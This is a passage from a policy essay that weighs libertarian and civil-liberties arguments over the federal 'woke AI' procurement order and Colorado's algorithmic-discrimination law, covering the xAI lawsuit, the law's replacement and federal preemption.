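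Purnell and Thierer's last objection is that officials who can decide what counts as ideological bias for contracts may get used to making that judgment about private speech in general. They note that this contradicts the administration's own view that government should stay out of private platforms' speech decisions.

They concede, however, that the order is unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment or change the course of the market, because it does not regulate how companies build or sell models. They regard state discrimination laws as the greater threat. Their case against the order therefore rests mostly on what later officials might do, which is harder to test than a present harm.

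Some of the same objections come from groups with quite different politics, whose agreement with R Street carries more weight than agreement among libertarians. In August 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three other civil-liberties organisations told the GSA that the principles were technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse (EPIC 2026).

Some libertarian organisations objected more strongly than others. Reason's *Here's How the AI Action Plan Will Accelerate—and Throttle—AI Innovation*, published that July, treated the order as less important than the plan's deregulation and mainly criticised industrial subsidies. It quoted Chilson's view that limiting the order to government purchases "solves most of the concerns". But Reason also asked what would happen to the Pentagon's $200 million contracts with companies whose models were openly biased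 or opaque. Mittelsteadt, at the Cato Institute, had already said the plan's biggest error was using purchasing power to shape ideology.

### Where buying ends and controlling speech begins

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to punish or compel private speech, but it does not oblige an agency to buy a chatbot it dislikes. Rozenshtein starts from *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the federal government could fund family-planning projects on condition that they gave no abortion counselling. The government did not have to pay for advice that doctors had a right to give, and clinics could still offer it in separate programmes.

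Later cases limited the principle. In 2001 the Court struck down a rule that stopped federally funded legal-aid lawyers from challenging welfare laws. In 2013 it struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its AIDS programme said but could not use the grant to dictate a group's beliefs outside it.

A company might sell the Treasury a neutral model and the public an openly left-wing one. Frazier and colleagues discuss nearly the same example, and Rozenshtein concludes that the order allows it, which makes the order lawful. If an agency refused to buy the neutral model until the company rewrote the public one, the situation would be much closer to the AIDS case.

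He sees little problem with the disclosure terms either. Courts let the government require businesses to publish factual and uncontroversial information, such as a list of ingredients, and he thinks a system prompt qualifies. In his written analysis, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, he calls the order "likely constitutional". He also doubts that any large AI company would sue the government while hoping to sell to it, so the courts may never rule on the order.

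The government could break the law in enforcing the rules even if the rules themselves are legal. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asks what would happen if an answer that offended the administration went viral and officials threatened the company's contracts to force a correction. The GSA's right to suspend a model at any time would make such a threat easy to carry out.

Courts have already ruled in a related dispute, though it concerned military use of a model rather than political slant. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California vacated the designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, Executive Functions reported. But an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different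 law in September 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026). The rulings suggest that a vendor can win a retaliation claim and still be shut out on other grounds.

### Whether the order changed public chatbots

Rufo and the R Street writers disagree about the order's likely effect. Rufo expects federal contracts to "profoundly influence" the future of AI, since the government is often the largest customer of big technology companies. If he is right, the legal defence is weaker, because Rozenshtein's confidence depends partly on the order having little effect on what ordinary users receive.

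Rozenshtein gives technical reasons to expect little effect. Disclosing a system prompt is easier than retraining a model, and training on much of the internet gives a developer only rough control over the political views a model absorbs. A company is therefore more likely to write a separate system prompt for federal users and leave everyone else's unchanged. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher on the same podcast, was less sure and asked whether companies might start altering their training data.

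There is no clear evidence so far that any company changed a public model because of the order. The day after the signing, OpenAI said its work on objectivity already made ChatGPT consistent with the order. Neither Will's reporting on the GSA clause nor *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) names a public chatbot that a company altered to comply. Meta's announcement about Llama 4 and the rightward changes to Grok both came before Trump signed the order. ChatGPT's leftward result in the Washington Post's disputed 2026 test also counts against a large shift in that product. However, a company could make a small change quietly and never explain why.

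Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. Merve Hickok, who leads policy work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, points out that the memo lets vendors evaluate their own models and requires changes to existing contracts only where "practicable". Most of the leading developers already had contracts. xAI's, signed in September 2025, supplies Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. At that price, the contract gives the government little financial leverage, though the hope of winning larger contracts may give it some.

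Grok is also an awkward case for the order's defenders. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation told the budget office that the model violated the order, citing responses that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned the Holocaust death toll. The administration kept expanding the use of Grok. If officials overlook one vendor's violation, the others have less reason to follow the rule as written and more reason to stay on good terms with the officials.

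### Pressure without a neutrality rule

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, pressured AI companies without relying on a neutrality rule. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records and suggested that the answers might amount to deceptive business practices. The ranking was an opinion on a contested question, and the First Amendment ordinarily protects such opinions. Brown, in Reason, called the letters harassment.

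Accounts from that summer mention no lawsuit, settlement or change to a chatbot, and the outcome of the inquiry is unclear. A company that receives such a letter still has to pay lawyers and search its files, whether or not the state has a case. The episode is also awkward for the market writers' own programme, because Bailey invoked existing consumer protection law, which Inserra and Ball both prefer to new AI statutes.

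A year later, Cato's Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) made a broader complaint in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, responding mainly to proposals for public ownership. Trump was exploring ways to give the public a financial stake in leading AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of the largest ones. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that a government cannot be a neutral referee if it both regulates a company and owns part of it. They predict that companies would learn that political favour can matter as much as a better product, and that start-ups would hire lobbyists. They add that a company might change how its model presents information to keep its favoured status.

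Huddleston and DeHaven list procurement, export controls and informal pressure as tools that officials can use to pick winners, and ask Congress to clarify the limits of each. Their main example from AI is an export control. In June 2026 the administration abruptly restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access for all users. Customers lost a product they relied on, but the restriction did not change any chatbot's politics. Huddleston and DeHaven also claim that political dependence would slant chatbots' answers, but they support this with an argument about incentives and give no example.

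## The case against state algorithmic-discrimination laws

Purnell and Thierer consider state algorithmic-discrimination laws the greater threat. Colorado passed the first comprehensive one, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it that May. The dispute is therefore about the law's text, because there are no examples of companies it burdened or applicants it protected.

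### How the Colorado law would have worked

The Colorado General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) applied mainly to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" or were a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions were those about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped with the decision and could change the result, so a company could not avoid the law just by having a person approve the final decision.

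The law covered developers, which build or substantially modify a system, and deployers, which use one. Both had to take reasonable care to protect Coloradans from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If a company met the law's detailed requirements, courts would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

A developer had to give its customers a summary of the training data, the system's known limitations and how it had tested for discrimination. A deployer had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a major change. The assessment covered the system's purpose, its data, any discrimination risks and the steps taken against them. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from most of these duties if, among other conditions, they did not train the system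 on their own data.

The law required that people be notified before a high-risk system was used to help make a decision about them. If the decision went against them, they could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

The later lawsuit centred on an exemption in the definition of algorithmic discrimination. The definition excluded the use of a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". For example, an employer could use AI to find more Black candidates and invite them to apply, but the exemption did not explicitly cover choosing among people who had already applied.

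### The case for testing in advance

A single rejection is weak evidence of discrimination to an applicant who cannot see the other scores. A pattern of discrimination appears only in the company's records, and a company that never checks them may not know about it either. Colorado's impact assessments would have required someone to check those records.

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC regretted the loss of "important safety and testing requirements" when Colorado replaced its AI law. It also pointed out that individuals could not sue under the new version. They could not sue under the old one either, so enforcing even the stronger law depended on an attorney general with the time and will to act.

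Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, conceded that the first was "pretty aggressive" but said he had never meant to hurt AI, which he called a great tool. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) also quotes James Coleman, the Senate president, who said he applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then applied as James two weeks later and got it. Coleman doesn't mention software, and a prejudiced recruiter would explain what happened just as well. But a program trained on that recruiter's decisions could repeat them across thousands of applications.

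### A hiring example

Suppose a Denver warehouse company has 80 interview slots and 200 applicants, 120 men and 80 women. Its AI tool has learned from past hires to mark down anyone with a gap in employment. Nobody programmed it to consider sex, but more of the women than the men have taken time off to look after children. The tool picks half the men and a quarter of the women, so the women's selection rate is 50% of the men's. American regulators have traditionally treated a figure below 80% as a warning sign of disparate impact.

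| Way of choosing | Men (of 120) | Women (of 80) | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI tool | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| The company's recruiters, without the tool | 64 | 16 | 38% |
| The tool, ignoring employment gaps | 50 | 30 | 90% |
| Everyone with a forklift certificate | 72 | 36 | 75% |

Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that if discrimination means any disparate impact on any group, almost every way of making decisions will discriminate. For example, requiring a forklift certificate for a job that involves driving forklifts is simple and involves no AI, but women's selection rate still falls below 80% of men's. The company did not cause the difference in how many men and women hold the certificate. Ball asks whether companies should try to change such facts about the world or "just be corporations".

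However, the Colorado law covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, and employers can generally defend a requirement that the job needs under American employment law, so the certificate requirement would probably survive. Ball was mainly criticising broader proposals, including the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was openly meant to go beyond existing law. His objection still partly applies to Colorado, because companies had to guard against foreseeable risks before any court had ruled on their systems. A nervous company might drop a sensible requirement to avoid having to defend it.

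Ball also insists that the right question about a biased algorithm is "as opposed to what?" In this example, the recruiters would have interviewed 16 women and the tool selects 20. If the company abandoned the tool for fear of the law, four women would lose interviews. But comparing the tool with human recruiters can set the standard too low. The company could interview 30 women by removing the penalty for employment gaps, and it would learn this only by counting, which is roughly what an impact assessment requires.

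Companies can count outcomes without a legal mandate, and Ball thinks a mandate costs too much. Writing in Hyperdimensional in February 2025, he cited an estimate that the European Union's AI Act would add 5 to 15% to corporate spending on AI, or 17% at most. That estimate predates ChatGPT and concerns a different law, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of Colorado's. He weighed the cost against a modest record of harm, citing a Washington Post survey of police departments that found eight false arrests caused by facial recognition. He would bet that the software makes fewer such mistakes than people do, but he knew of no study that had compared them.

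### Warnings about a patchwork

Thierer already opposed such laws before ChatGPT's release. In *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations*, Chilson and Thierer (2022) predicted that state rules would multiply and conflict, and that many would treat algorithms as "guilty until proven innocent". They also argued that certifying an algorithm alone would mean little, because a learning system's behaviour depends on its data, and that developers who release new versions weekly or even daily could not wait for officials to approve each one.

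They preferred voluntary checks and existing law, as Inserra later did. They also criticised conservative proposals, including Senator Josh Hawley's bill to make large technology companies prove through outside audits that their moderation was politically unbiased. They warned that liberals would use such laws as precedents.

The prediction about numbers was largely right. In February 2025 Ball listed ten other states where lawmakers were considering or preparing bills much like Colorado's. He complained that the bills varied considerably even though many of their sponsors belonged to the same multistate working group. Colorado's was the only bill of its kind that had passed by then, and the state's task force had spent months on amendments and still disagreed about what "substantial factor" should mean.

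In their R Street commentary, Purnell and Thierer traced these bills to Biden's Blueprint and called them "DEI-inspired", which fairly describes where some of the ideas came from. But calling them a "woke AI" problem also suggests that the laws would give chatbots a political slant, which a rule about mortgage scores need not do.

### Free speech and interstate commerce

Inserra (2026), in *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, makes the connection to speech. Inserra compares a developer's choices about training data and answers to the work of a newspaper's editorial board, and argues that the First Amendment protects them in the same way. He relies on five Supreme Court cases:

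- *Hurley* (1995) let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay group despite a state anti-discrimination law. A speaker did not need a single clear message to have First Amendment rights.
- *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) applied similar reasoning to social media companies' choices about which posts to show.
- *Masterpiece Cakeshop* (2018) found that Colorado officials had shown hostility to a baker's religious beliefs. Inserra accepts that this ruling was narrow.
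- *303 Creative* (2023) held that Colorado could not force a website designer to create messages she disagreed with.
- *Chiles* (2026) ruled eight to one for a Christian counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, because the ban favoured one viewpoint.

Inserra sees the same fault in the diversity exemption. He argues that Colorado would punish AI output that supports discrimination it dislikes and permit output that supports discrimination it favours. But he quotes the exemption without the words about expanding a pool, which makes it sound much broader than it is. The exemption still favours one purpose over others, so the omission doesn't entirely defeat his argument.

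A bigger difficulty is that all five cases involved somebody communicating with an audience or a client. A score that gets an application rejected is closer to refusing to hire, which states have long regulated. In *303 Creative*, Colorado accepted that the designer's work was expressive, but it would hardly accept that a credit score is. Inserra's argument is stronger for general-purpose chatbots, because if a developer has to make a model safe for recruiters, the changes may also affect its answers to everyone else.

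Inserra credits Huddleston with a separate argument about the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits a state's power to burden trade with other states even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes the argument in detail. Colorado's law protected any Colorado resident, wherever the resident was and wherever the developer had built the system. xAI is based in California and has no offices in Colorado, so it argues that Colorado was regulating work done entirely elsewhere.

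A company that cannot easily build a separate model for each state may end up applying the strictest state's rules everywhere. But Colorado's law covered only companies doing business in the state, and states often set conditions for goods that come from elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's housing rules for pigs whose pork is sold there, which apply even to farmers in other states. The ruling makes the commerce argument harder to win, although the costs of conflicting state rules remain a good reason for Congress to act.

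### Whether the law reached chatbots

Colorado's statute listed technologies that were not high-risk, such as spreadsheets and spell-checkers. The last item was technology that talks with consumers in natural language to provide information, make recommendations and answer questions, provided it had a use policy prohibiting content that was "discriminatory or harmful". Any listed technology was still high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one.

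Supporters can point out that this left ordinary conversation alone. Even a slanted answer to a student's question about the minimum wage was not a consequential decision. The statute also stated that it imposed no obligation that would adversely affect freedom of speech. The main duty that clearly applied to everyday chatbot use was to disclose that the chatbot was an AI system, unless this was obvious.

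Critics can argue that a state that offers legal protection only to chatbots with a policy against "harmful" content is telling developers what their speech rules should contain. The statute did not define "harmful". A company that advertised an uncensored chatbot would have had to choose between that selling point and the legal protection.

On a close reading, the condition had little legal effect. With or without such a policy, a chatbot was high-risk only if it influenced a consequential decision. Developers would still have felt pressure to adopt a policy, since few lawyers would advise a client to go without one that the statute mentions by name.

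xAI had a more direct reason for concern. Its complaint says that recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés and that mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting, which would make Grok high-risk. If so, xAI would have owed a duty of care, though only for risks from Grok's "intended and contracted uses". It might have met that duty with special instructions for business customers, leaving the public chatbot unchanged. The law could have reached Grok as a hiring tool, then, but it gave Colorado no general power to correct political slant.

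An early draft of Texas's law would have covered unintended discrimination and created a council with power to issue binding rules. Ball, in an essay that the Foundation for American Innovation republished, called the draft by far the most aggressive AI regulation with a serious chance of passing. According to Inserra, the final version punishes discrimination only where there is some intent. Under that standard, Texas could not punish the warehouse company for interviewing too few women unless somebody had meant to exclude them. This gives companies more certainty, but it doesn't cover software that copies old hiring patterns by accident, which is what most worries supporters of Colorado's law. Inserra still expects the Texas law's vague duties to make developers restrict lawful speech to please Texas officials.

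### The lawsuit and the replacement

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. Besides the speech and commerce claims, it argued that the law was too vague and that the diversity exemption denied equal protection. The federal government joined the case on 24 April. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, describe this as the first time federal authorities had joined a suit against a state AI law.

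The Justice Department (2026) based its case on equal protection rather than speech. It argued that a company facing liability for unequal results would adjust its system by race or sex to even them out, so the state would be forcing it to discriminate. In the warehouse example, adding points to every woman's score would be such an adjustment, but ignoring employment gaps would not, because that rule would apply to men and women alike. A broad victory for the department could also weaken older laws against disparate impact, which are among the existing civil rights laws that Ball wants officials to use instead of new AI statutes.

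Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law dropped the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It also excludes natural-language systems used only to provide information or to generate content that plays no part in a decision.

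The revised law still requires companies to notify people when automated systems help to judge them. After a bad outcome, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider, where that is commercially reasonable. The attorney general remains the only enforcer and the penalty is still $20,000, but until 2030 the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation first. If someone sues under the state's older discrimination laws, courts will divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault.

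This is fairly close to what Ball wanted, since existing law decides what counts as discrimination. The notices also help with a weakness in his approach, because a rejected applicant will at least know that software was involved. But a woman the warehouse company turned down would still not learn that the tool had picked women at half the rate of men, and this law would not require the company to find out.

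The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state is still writing the rules for it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The same rulemaking covers a separate Colorado statute on chatbot safety, so the state now also regulates conversational AI directly.

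No court has ruled on xAI's constitutional claims. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), a magistrate judge stayed the case on 27 April and barred Weiser from starting to enforce the old law or its replacement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for an injunction. xAI must file that motion within 28 days of the final rules, and it had not done so by mid-November. It may have to rewrite its complaint because the duties and the exemption it attacked are gone. EPIC thinks some or all of the claims may now be moot.

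### Preemption

The writers would rather have Congress settle the matter than fight each state in court. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year pause that would have used federal funding to discourage state AI rules. EPIC notes that 40 attorneys general, including Weiser, opposed it, while Polis supported it despite having signed Colorado's law. After the Senate removed the pause, Purnell and Thierer urged Congress to try again. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* observed in 2026 that legislative attempts to preempt state laws had so far failed, and that the Justice Department might be starting to seek preemption through the courts.

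President Trump's December 2025 order prepared for that by criticising Colorado's law by name and telling the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal still singled out Colorado's 2024 law, even though it had been repealed.

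It is odd for people who distrust central power to ask the federal government to overrule the states. They praise competition among chatbots, and states compete for business too. Colorado's leaders worried publicly that the state's algorithmic-discrimination law would drive business away, and the legislature replaced it before it took effect. That could show that states correct their own mistakes, although Colorado was also under pressure from a federal lawsuit at the time.

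The writers answer that a state AI law also affects people outside the state. If developers cannot build a separate model for each state, Colorado's legislators end up governing people who never voted for them and who cannot avoid the law by living elsewhere. Inserra adds that conservative states could pass laws demanding the opposite of what Colorado wants. This is a good argument against state rules on how companies train a national model, but a much weaker one against requiring a Denver employer to tell a Denver applicant about its software.

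Purnell and Thierer also approve of the AI Action Plan's proposal to limit some federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules, though they object to how the 2025 order uses federal money. They could reply that the funding threat discourages regulation while the contract terms police speech. But a future administration could use the same leverage to make states adopt stricter rules.
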